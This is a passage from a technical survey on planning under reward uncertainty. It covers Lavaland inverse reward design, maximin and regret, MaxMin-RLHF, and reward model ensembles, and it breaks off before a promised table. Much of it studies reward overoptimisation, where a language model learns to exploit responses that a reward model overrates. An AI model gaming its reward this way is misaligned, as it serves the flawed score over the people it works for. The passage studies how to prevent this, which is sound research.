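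The robot then draws a sample of weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and chooses the path with the best worst-case score:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s\in\xi}\min_i\,w_i\cdot\phi(s).$$

Because the minimum is inside the sum, the robot can use a different candidate for each step. This is more pessimistic than finding the worst candidate for the whole path, but it worked substantially better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the reason is the limited sample. With a separate minimum for each step, one candidate that gives lava a low reward is enough to keep the robot off it, whereas a single minimum for the whole path requires one candidate to represent the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

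The experiments test the method in Lavaland, a grid in which a robot has to reach a target. The training maps are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps are 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot has a feature for lava that was never relevant in training. In a harder version, it receives 50 numbers for each square, which vary randomly around values that depend on the terrain. The designer wants to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava might exist. A linear model fitted to 1,000 lava-free examples converts the 50 numbers into a reward, so its output for lava is arbitrary.

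The cautious robot avoided lava in both versions, whereas a robot that took the written reward literally could drive through it. The task became much harder for both robots when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it was quite likely to label some of the lava as target. In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The written reward might rely on either sensor, so the cautious robot went to the square that both identified as the target.

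The same caution makes the robot avoid good things it has never seen, such as a pot of gold. The method also needs at least one candidate reward that is reasonably close to the true one. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no set of weights on those values would express what the designer wanted. No human designers took part, and in the simpler versions a program picked the written reward at random.

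A cautious robot can become less timid by asking about unfamiliar things as they turn up. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) collects new environments in batches and has a person pick which of several reward functions produces the best behaviour in each one. The robot plans for the worst case in the meantime, so it can be cautious about lava at first and stop avoiding gold later.

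### Why worst-case scores need a reference point

Maximin compares scores from different rewards, and these scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every plan's score under reward A doesn't change which plan scores highest under A, but it can change which plan has the highest minimum across rewards. The designer of the robot with three plans could set a zero for each reward by picking one plan as the reference and subtracting its score under that reward from the scores of all three.

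| Reference plan | Shortcut's lowest score | Detour's lowest score | Lowest score for doing nothing | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | −6 | −8 | Shortcut |
| Detour | −9 | 0 | −4 | Detour |
| Do nothing | −10 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the robot chooses whichever plan is the reference if no other plan beats it under every candidate reward. In their method, the zero point of the reward depends on how someone encoded the features, so the robot's choice could depend on an arbitrary programming decision.

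Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three choices of baseline. If the robot's starting state scores zero, the robot tends to stay there when it is very unsure. If the average features from training score zero, it tries to behave as it would have in training. The third choice compares each path with all the other paths under the same reward. The training average worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps usually had a path like those in training. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

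Minimax regret has a built-in reference point, since it compares each plan's score with the best possible score under the same reward. But it is still sensitive to scale. If the designer multiplies reward A by ten, the largest regret rises to 40 for the detour and 80 for doing nothing, but stays at 10 for the shortcut. The robot therefore takes the shortcut, although the ranking of plans under A hasn't changed.

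### Blending the average with the worst cases

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL), Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) maximise a blend of the mean and conditional value at risk. They give two examples of why the right amount of caution varies. A self-driving car that sees a strange object in the road should assume it is dangerous, but a robot vacuum cleaner that comes to an unfamiliar floor pattern can probably carry on.

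To find the best policy, they use a formula for conditional value at risk that works with any sample of rewards. If $X$ is the policy's score under a randomly drawn reward and $q$ is the fraction of worst cases, it equals

$$\max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma-\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\sigma-X,\,0)\big]\Big).$$

For the shortcut, with $q$ at two thirds, the best $\sigma$ is 10. The expected shortfall below 10 is a third of 18, or 6, so the formula gives $10-6/\tfrac23=1$, as before. The formula turns the whole problem into a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. A laptop could solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

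One of their tests uses a factory machine that ages through four stages. At each stage the agent can replace parts, which is expensive, or do nothing, which is usually cheap but occasionally very costly, especially late in the machine's life. They drew 2,000 possible rewards and looked at the worst 1 per cent. An agent that considers only the mean never replaces anything, while one that considers only the worst cases sometimes replaces parts at the second and third stages and always does at the fourth. Agents that weighed both did much better in the worst cases and only slightly worse on average.

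The other test also shows why a reference point matters. An agent watches a demonstrator walk to an exit over white squares, then has to reach the exit from a place where the shortest path crosses red ones. When it maximises its score in the worst 5 per cent of cases, it takes a short cut through a red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and a long walk over them is therefore risky too. If the agent instead maximises the worst-case difference between its own score and the demonstrator's, it avoids red entirely. The demonstrator also walked over white squares, so any penalty for them lowers both scores, and red is the main remaining risk.

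The linear programme requires a complete model of the world. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to agents that learn by trial and error. The agent tries out its current policy and scores the same attempts under every candidate reward. When it adjusts its policy, it gives extra weight to the rewards under which it did worst. With $\lambda$ at 0.8 and $q$ at 0.05, for example, a reward in the worst twentieth counts six times as much as an equally probable reward outside it.

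Two of their experiments compare this method with an agent that maximises the mean of the same candidate rewards. In TrashBot, a robot uses three comparisons between demonstrations to learn to pick up rubbish and keep out of a grey border. In Reacher, a robot arm moves to a target, and a region that no demonstration entered sometimes lies in the way.

| Test | Average per episode | Mean reward | Blend |
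|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | pieces of rubbish collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot | steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher | steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Reacher | steps in the unknown region | 13.5 | 1.7 |

In the demonstrations, picking up rubbish went together with being in the white area, so the mean reward gave about equal weight to both, and a robot could score well on it by just staying in the white area. Many of the individual candidates gave the white area a negative weight, so the cautious robot had to pick up rubbish to do well under these too, and it collected five times as much.

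The method also did better than five others at the Atari game Boxing, with an average score of 23.9 against at most 1.7. But for TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report results for the $\lambda$ that worked best, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose $\lambda$ that way. The best values, 0.8 and 0.3, were also far apart. Training sometimes became unstable when $\lambda$ was close to zero. In a navigation test, the agent trained only on the worst cases did worse, both on average and in the worst cases, than the agent trained with $\lambda$ at 0.2.

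### When the candidates belong to different people

If the rewards belong to different groups of people, they can all be right, and choosing cautiously becomes a matter of fairness. *MaxMin-RLHF*, by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), applies maximin to language models that serve several groups.

Its argument begins with what happens when developers fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons. The model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much of the data each group provides. Suppose 80 per cent of the comparisons come from one group and 20 per cent from another. The average is then four times as far from the minority's preferences as from the majority's. In general, if group $u$ provides a share $\eta_u$ of the data, the distance between the parameters $\theta$ of the single reward and those of the group's own reward satisfies

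$$\|\theta-\theta_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $D$ limits the size of the features that the reward model uses. Chakraborty and colleagues derive from this a minimum gap between how well the trained language model serves the group and how well a model trained for that group alone would. The gap grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

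They call this an impossibility result, but it applies to more than averaging. If two groups want different answers to the same prompt, no single model can be ideal for both, including one trained with maximin. The objective can only change who bears the loss:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u]\;-\;\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In practice, nobody may know who belongs to which group. The program therefore starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats. Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

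In a small test with GPT-2, four fifths of the comparisons favoured positive film reviews and the rest favoured short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews that were too long, while the maximin model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the people who gave the feedback. The table shows how often the single reward model predicted each group's choices correctly, and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

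| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Maximin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

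When the majority outnumbered the minority 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. On two other pairs of groups, maximin also gave the minority a win rate about ten points higher than a single reward did at 10:1, without lowering the majority's. But the program learned to sort people into groups from data in which the two groups were the same size, so the comparison at 1:1 is probably the fairest. The minority gained eight points there, in a test with only 50 prompts. Chakraborty and colleagues also told the program that there were two groups.

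Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding a constant to one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged but can change which group seems worst off. The designer has to put the groups on a common scale, which requires a judgement about fairness that the comparisons can't settle. Maximin also gives a group of three people as much influence as a group of three million, and a group that nothing satisfies could determine the model's behaviour.

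### Caution around a single learned reward

Developers with only one reward can build a set from all the rewards close enough to it. Some ordinary training methods do this implicitly. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably, and *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that the total with this bonus equals the policy's worst-case score over a set of similar rewards. But the rewards in this set can't be much lower than the original, so the bonus offers little protection when the written reward is badly wrong, as it is for something like lava.

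For language models, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) balances the score from a main reward model against the lowest score in a set of alternatives. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead minimises the largest regret across all average rewards within a certain distance of the learned one. If nothing restricts how the model may answer different prompts, the problem splits into a separate one for each prompt.

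Minimax regret can be more useful than maximin here because it can make the model hedge even when all the scores are equally uncertain, whereas maximin makes a difference only when some scores are less certain than others. Suppose two responses have learned scores of 1 and 0, and each score could be wrong by up to 1 in either direction. Maximin lowers both scores by 1, so the model still always gives the first response, as it would if the scores were exact. Its largest regret is then 1, which occurs if the true scores are 0 and 1. A model that gives the first response three quarters of the time has a largest regret of only 0.75.

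Other recent work tries to narrow the set of possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) identifies the rewards compatible with several demonstrators, none of whom has to behave optimally. It proves that this set shrinks steadily as demonstrations are added, and tests the approach on a gridworld and on fine-tuning a language model.

### When no policy has a good worst case

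All of these methods depend on leaving most rewards out. In his thesis, Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, shows what happens when the set is too large. He measures the share of the attainable value that a policy loses, which doesn't depend on a reward's scale or zero point:

$$L(\pi,R)=\frac{V^*_R-V^\pi_R}{V^*_R-V^{\min}_R},$$

where $V^{\min}_R$ is the value of the worst possible policy. The share is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. Now suppose the set contains both a reward $R$ and its opposite, $-R$. Reversing the reward reverses the sign of every value, so the best policy becomes the worst and

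$$L(\pi,-R)=\frac{V^\pi_R-V^{\min}_R}{V^*_R-V^{\min}_R}=1-L(\pi,R).$$

The two shares add up to 1, so every policy loses at least half of the attainable value under one of the two rewards. Turner calls this a no-free-lunch theorem.

In the worst case, a policy loses at least half of the attainable value, and often much more. Suppose the agent can bring about only one of ten possible outcomes, and each of ten rewards assigns value to a different one. At least one outcome then has a probability of at most a tenth, so the agent loses at least 90 per cent of the attainable value under the reward for that outcome.

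*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) had proved a similar result for agents that can't trust the rewards they observe. If any kind of error is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. In its example, a robot suspects that the high reward it observes in the shower is an error and bakes cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could just as well be the error.

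Observing people's behaviour can't rule out the opposite rewards without further assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable account of how the person chooses actions. Someone who always walks round the calibration machine might want to protect it, or might want to break it but consistently choose actions that don't. Inverse reward design rules out the second explanation by assuming that designers usually write rewards that serve their aims, which is why its $\beta$ is positive.

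Even so, where there is no evidence, the candidate rewards still include opposites. In Lavaland, the written reward doesn't specify whether lava is good or bad. Suppose lava is worth either 10 or −10, and going round it reduces the reward by 1. The robot's regret for going round is 11 if lava is good, and its regret for driving through is 9 if lava is bad. If it must choose one or the other, it drives through the lava under minimax regret. Under maximin it goes round, as long as the reference point makes familiar ground a safe default. The method's success in Lavaland therefore depends heavily on the assumption that unfamiliar things are more likely to be disastrous than wonderful, or at least that missing something wonderful matters less.

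An agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion by learning more about the true reward. But Turner shows that promising to reveal the true reward later is often not enough. If the agent has to make an irreversible choice before then, it may still be unable to avoid a large loss in the worst case.

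## How reward model ensembles are built and combined

For language models, human comparisons between pairs of responses usually provide the evidence that rules out most rewards. The members of a reward model ensemble all fit the same comparisons but may disagree about responses unlike any in the data.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model usually starts as a trained language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small output layer, called a head, that gives a single number. They train the network on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt $x$, the response $y^+$ that somebody preferred and the response $y^-$ that they rejected.

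The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice:

$$P(y^+\text{ preferred}\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

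$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

This loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other response and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. In the second case, training pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the other's nearly three times as strongly.

The comparisons determine the scale of the scores. If 73 per cent of people prefer one response to another, the scores of the two responses should differ by about 1 in any reward model that fits the data well.

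### Giving the scores a common zero

As with the reward models for different groups of people, the comparisons don't determine the zero point of a model's scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) points out that the resulting offset can be a different number $C(x)$ for each prompt $x$, so a developer can't remove it by subtracting one number from all of the model's scores.

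Adding a constant offset to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt is harmless when developers use only that model or average several, because every response's final score shifts by the same amount. But an offset can change which response has the highest minimum score. Suppose model A scores the first response 2 points higher than the second, and model B scores the second 1 point higher than the first. If an offset puts all of A's scores above B's, the minimums are B's scores and the second response ranks first. If an offset puts all of B's scores above A's, the first response does.

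| Score | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 1 |
| Model B with 5 added | 5 | 6 |
| Lower of the two, with 5 added to B | 3 | 1 |

Adding 5 to model B's scores changes which response has the higher minimum, from the second to the first. The mean favours the first response by 0.5 both before and after the change. If the offsets are large, the minimum always comes from the model with the lowest offset and the median from the one with the middle offset, so the ensemble behaves like a single reward model chosen by accident. A variance penalty has the same problem, because the models' scores for the second response agree exactly before the change and differ by 5 after it.

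Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small term to the loss for each comparison:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The original loss is indifferent to the offset, so the new term decides it and centres each pair of scores on zero. Model A's scores become 1 and −1, and model B's become −0.5 and 0.5. The first response now has the higher minimum, whatever offsets the models had before.

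The choice of zero is still a convention. Zero is set relative to the responses in the training data, much like the baseline that worked best in Lavaland. Reward models that learn from separate ratings, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't need the extra term because the ratings already have a zero.

### Making the members differ

The way to get several complete reward models that takes the least compute is to fine-tune copies of one pretrained network with different random seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using the same settings for every member. The seed changed only the head's starting values and the order of the training examples. They trained each member on all the data because training on less made the individual models worse.

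Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the seed used in pretraining, the much longer stage in which a network learns language from large amounts of text. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The resulting ensembles were more varied and worked better, but few developers could afford to pretrain a large model five times just to score responses.

Putting several heads on one network takes much less compute than using separate reward models, because the network processes each response once and each head then gives its own score. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained three heads and took the lowest score. Language models trained with these heads did about as well as those trained with three separate reward models, and the heads needed one pass through the data instead of three.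 But all the heads use the same representation of the response, so none of them can detect a detail that the network has lost. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which disagreement among such heads was only weakly related to actual errors. They suspect the results differ because the tasks were different.

Low-rank adapters are a middle option between separate networks and separate heads. Developers freeze the pretrained network and train a small correction to its weight matrices for each member. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 17 million entries. Storing its correction as the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix takes only about 66,000 entries, or 0.4 per cent as many. Additional members therefore need little extra storage, but the corrections affect calculations throughout the network, so scoring a response still takes a separate run for each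 member.

| Source of difference | What developers train for $k$ members | What they store | Runs per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | $k$ networks from scratch | $k$ networks | $k$ |
| Fine-tuning seed | $k$ copies of one pretrained network | $k$ networks | $k$ |
| Low-rank adapters | $k$ small corrections | one network and $k$ corrections | $k$ |
| Heads | one network with $k$ heads | about one network | 1 |

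### Combining the scores

Coste and colleagues compare three rules for turning the members' scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ for a response into one reward:

$$\text{mean:}\quad \mu=\frac1k\sum_i r_i$$

$$\text{worst case:}\quad \min_i r_i$$

$$\text{variance-penalised:}\quad \mu-\lambda\sigma^2,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1k\sum_i(r_i-\mu)^2$$

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. Its mean score is 1.4, its lowest score is −1 and its variance is 1.44, so with $\lambda$ at 0.5 the variance-penalised score is 0.68. If all ten models give a second response a score of 1, it gets 1 under every rule. The first response, on which the models disagree, therefore ranks higher by the mean but lower by the minimum and the variance-penalised score.

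The mean offers limited protection against a faulty member. If one model in five overestimates a response by 10 points, the mean rises by 2, which may be enough for the language model to exploit. The worst-case rule, which is maximin applied to each response separately, prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the response. It also has no setting to tune. But if a single member wrongly gives a good response a low score, the combined score will be low too.

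The variance penalty uses every member's score, but it penalizes unusually high scores as much as unusually low ones. If eight models gave −1 and two gave 2, the mean would be −0.4 and the variance 1.44. With the penalty weight $\lambda$ at 0.5, the response would score −1.12, lower than any of the ten models scored it.

### Testing the rules against a stand-in for people

Measuring overoptimisation directly would require people to judge a huge number of responses. Coste and colleagues instead used a method introduced by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. The gold model labels the preferred response in each training pair, smaller reward models learn from those labels, and the gold model then scores the responses that the smaller models reward.

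Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a language model with 1.4 billion. Most of the reward models had 44 million parameters, and each ensemble had five members. The training data covered 46,000 prompts. In half of the experiments, they reversed a random 25 per cent of the gold model's choices, because human raters typically agree with each other only 60 to 75 per cent of the time.

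They first tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the program returns the one with the highest reward. A larger $n$ gives more opportunities to find a response that the reward model overrates. The distance from the original model, measured by KL divergence, is roughly

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 8.4 at the largest $n$ they tried, 12,500. Generating and scoring that many responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a processor used for training AI models.

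All three rules led to final gold scores higher than the average for single reward models, by about 30 per cent without label noise and about 75 per cent with it. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no overoptimisation in either setting, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The percentages are a rough guide to how much better the responses were, because they depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale.

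Coste and colleagues then trained the language model with PPO for 3,000 steps. Training is a harder test because the model can learn to produce responses it would almost never have written before. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. With a penalty of 0.01, they eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and that penalty substantially reduced the final gold score. An ensemble can therefore let the language model move further from its starting point before the reward becomes misleading.

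With noisy labels, training the language model on the mean of the five reward models' scores increased the variance among those scores to about 2.5 times its starting value. With a variance penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$), the variance grew by only about 20 per cent. Training on the mean evidently moved the language model towards responses that some reward models overrated.

Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little. Most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked. The cautious rules still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the language model.

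The type of noise probably favoured the ensembles, though. If everyone prefers one response and a random quarter of the labels are wrong, that response still wins 75 per cent of its comparisons. Random mistakes make the scores less stable without reversing the preference, and combining several models reduces that instability. But human mistakes often lean in one direction, such as towards longer answers. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used real human preferences for two of their three tasks, found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. The choice of combining rule made little difference in their experiments, although the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum did worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

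### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules are all limits or approximations of a single formula. They derive it by imagining an opponent who tries to make a response's reward as low as possible. The ensemble starts by giving each member's score the same probability, $p_i=1/k$. The opponent may replace these with other probabilities $q_i$, but has to pay $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The cautious reward is the lowest total that the opponent can achieve:

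$$\tilde r=\min_q\Big[\sum_i q_i r_i+\beta\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\Big].$$

To find the minimum, define

$$Z=\sum_i p_i e^{-r_i/\beta},\qquad q^*_i=\frac{p_i e^{-r_i/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The $q^*_i$ add up to 1, and taking logarithms gives $r_i=-\beta\log Z-\beta\log(q^*_i/p_i)$. If we substitute this for $r_i$, the $p_i$ cancel and the opponent's total becomes

$$-\beta\log Z+\beta\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{q^*_i}.$$

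The remaining sum is the KL divergence of $q$ from $q^*$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $q^*$, so that is what the opponent chooses. The cautious reward is therefore

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

When $\beta$ is very large, changing the probabilities is too expensive for the opponent and the formula gives the mean. When $\beta$ is close to zero, changing them is almost free, so the opponent puts nearly all the probability on the lowest score and the formula gives the worst case. Between these limits, the formula expands into a series:

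$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed distance from the mean. It is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. Stopping after the second term gives the variance-penalised rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. This is exact if the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, because all the later terms are then zero.

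The ten models from the earlier example, eight of which give 2 and two −1, are far from a bell curve. At $\beta=1$, the exact reward is

$$-\log\big(0.8\,e^{-2}+0.2\,e^{1}\big)=-\log 0.652\approx 0.43,$$

while the Gaussian approximation gives $1.4-1.44/2=0.68$.

| $\beta$ | Opponent's probability on the two low scores | Exact reward | Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.32 | 1.33 |
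| 1 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | −0.60 | −1.48 |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | −0.92 | −13.00 |

At $\beta=1$, the approximation isn't cautious enough, because it doesn't capture how far the two low scores lie below the others. At $\beta=0.25$, it is too cautious and gives a reward below −1, the lowest score from any member. A bell curve has no lowest value, so the opponent in the approximation can put probability on scores far lower than any of the ten models gave.

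Hahami and colleagues suggest setting the opponent's $\beta$ to the strength of the KL penalty in training, which would leave no $\lambda$ to tune, though they stress that the two numbers have different roles and need not be equal. Coste and colleagues' results suggest that the difference matters. Their KL penalty of 0.01 would imply a $\lambda$ of 50, 500 times the 0.1 they used in one of their PPO tests. Hahami and colleagues think a freely chosen $\lambda$ may partly compensate for ensembles whose disagreement is a poor measure of their uncertainty, but their paper has no training experiments that would settle which value is better.

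They recommend the Gaussian approximation as a default for small ensembles, since the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71 per cent with five models. With few members, the exact formula tends to overestimate the cautious reward, but it can never fall below the lowest score, so it seems preferable when $\beta$ is small.

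The derivation assumes caution. In a second derivation, Hahami and colleagues treat a high reward as evidence that a response is good and average over the uncertainty about the reward, which gives $+\beta\log$ of the mean of $e^{r/\beta}$. For the ten models at $\beta=1$, this is 1.79, above the mean, so disagreement between the models raises the combined reward. A cautious rule still makes sense because training a language model tends to favor overrated responses, much as the imaginary opponent would.

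### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running several large reward models on every response takes a lot of compute. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into a single network. Developers still have to fine-tune every model, but they can then discard the originals and score each response with one run of the averaged network.

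It is surprising that weight averaging works, because a network's output is not a simple sum of its weights. Two networks trained from scratch may learn the same things but store them in different places, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated parts. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network usually stay close enough for the averaged network to be at least as accurate as its members are on average. Weight averaging therefore can't combine networks with different pretraining seeds, although these make the most varied ensembles. Ramé and colleagues get some variety by changing the data order, the learning rate and the earlier training checkpoint each copy starts from.

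On new summaries, averaging weights was about as accurate as averaging scores. But when Ramé and colleagues reversed a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels and did better on new summaries. They explain this using a simplified two-layer network. If a training run learns to use some feature of the text with probability $p$, averaging many models' scores gives that feature a weight proportional to $p$. Averaging their weights gives it $p^2$, because the feature has to survive in both layers. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight either way, but one that a fifth of the runs learn falls to 0.2 with averaged scores and to 0.04 with averaged weights. Weight averaging therefore mostly removes features that only a few runs learn, but it keeps mistakes that all the runs share.

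Ramé and colleagues then trained language models to write summaries. An AI labeller preferred summaries from a model trained with the weight-averaged reward model to those from a model trained with the best single reward model 79.4 per cent of the time. The same labeller had produced the training comparisons, so this result measures agreement with the labeller more than with people. Averaging the weights of ten reward models instead of six delayed overoptimisation but didn't raise the highest score reached. They also tried averaging reward models' scores, but used only two models to limit the computing resources needed. Averaging the weights of two models worked better than averaging the scores of two, so the advantage of weight averaging didn't come only from using more models.

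A weight-averaged model gives only one score per response, so nobody can tell whether its members would have disagreed. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules therefore can't be used with it.

Fu and Xue (2026) also merge several sets of weights into one network in *UMM-RM*, but they train them together. They make eight copies of some of the network's layers. One copy, the shared expert, processes every input, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of the other seven. After training, they merge the eight copies using coefficients tuned on 1,000 comparisons. In PPO training with one small base model, the merged reward model generally led to higher gold scores than a weight average or a four-member ensemble under any of the three rules, if the reward model had been trained with four or six of the seven copies active at a time. Gold scores still declined after their peak.

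The reward models in this comparison were weak. On a test of predicting which answer people found more helpful, where random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, a single reward model was right 44.6 per cent of the time, the ensembles about 55 per cent and the best merged model 57.6 per cent. The ranking of the methods therefore might not hold for the much better reward models that large developers use.

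### Use in large-scale training

Published accounts of large-scale training describe both single reward models and combined ones. *Gemma* (2024), on the first of Google's open Gemma models, describes one reward function fitted to human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists several sources of reward, including weight-averaged reward models, the results of running the model's code, and checks of its answers to maths problems.

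In *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google's translation researchers trained models of up to 27 billion parameters with five scores. Two estimate translation errors, one measures overlap with a reference translation, one penalises phrases that a native speaker wouldn't use, and one is a general reward model. The scores don't all estimate the same thing, and they came on different scales, so the researchers had to rescale some of them, for example by doubling the overlap score, before adding them up.

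Adding scores is equivalent to averaging them, so it doesn't penalize disagreement. In tests with professional translators, the 27-billion-parameter model made fewer or less serious errors than the original Gemma 3 in seven of ten language pairs. It did worse from Japanese to English, mainly because it mistranslated names. These results don't isolate the ensemble's effect, because the new model was also trained on many additional translations and the report doesn't compare using five scores with using one.

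Many developers still use a single reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists ensembles as one of several ways to make rewards more robust, along with Bayesian methods and controls on length. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, combines one openly available reward model with a penalty on long responses. The penalty targets a known mistake and takes almost no computation.

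Developers may not need a learned reward when a program can check the answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that all the reinforcement learning prompts for Mellum 2 had answers that a program could check, so the developers avoided training a reward model whose noise might dominate the learning signal. Ensembles are therefore mainly for qualities that a program can't verify, such as tone or helpfulness.

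*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) also describes reliance on a single reward model as common, and discusses a way to use several with less computation than an ensemble. A router picks the most suitable reward model for each input, so only that one has to run. This uses the models' different strengths, but it gives only one score per response, so disagreement between models can't be used to detect mistakes.

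## Errors that every member of an ensemble shares

Combining reward models can correct a mistake only if some of the models don't make it. If all members of an ensemble share an error, neither averaging their scores nor taking the lowest one removes it. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors in 2023, using the networks they had pretrained with different seeds.

### Equal accuracy, different rewards

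They fine-tuned each of their five pretrained networks five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing news summaries that don't contradict the article. On new examples similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones picked the Reddit summary that people preferred 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

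The models differed much more when one of them chose among many responses. For each Reddit post, Eisenstein and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries. By that model's own scores, the chosen summary was 2.21 points better than a random one. The improvement was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed but a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with a different pretraining seed. About an eighth of the apparent improvement therefore depended on the pretraining seed, and slightly less on the fine-tuning seed. Two models chose the same summary in 43 per cent of cases if they shared a pretraining seed, and in 26 per cent if they did not.

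This explains why ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. When the mean score of five large reward models was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the starting model 90.0 per cent of the time with five pretraining seeds and 87.3 per cent with five fine-tuning seeds. With a single reward model, the figure was 85.3 per cent.

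The gap was larger when the language model was trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows results for helpful replies with the smallest reward models, and a larger reward model scored the replies.

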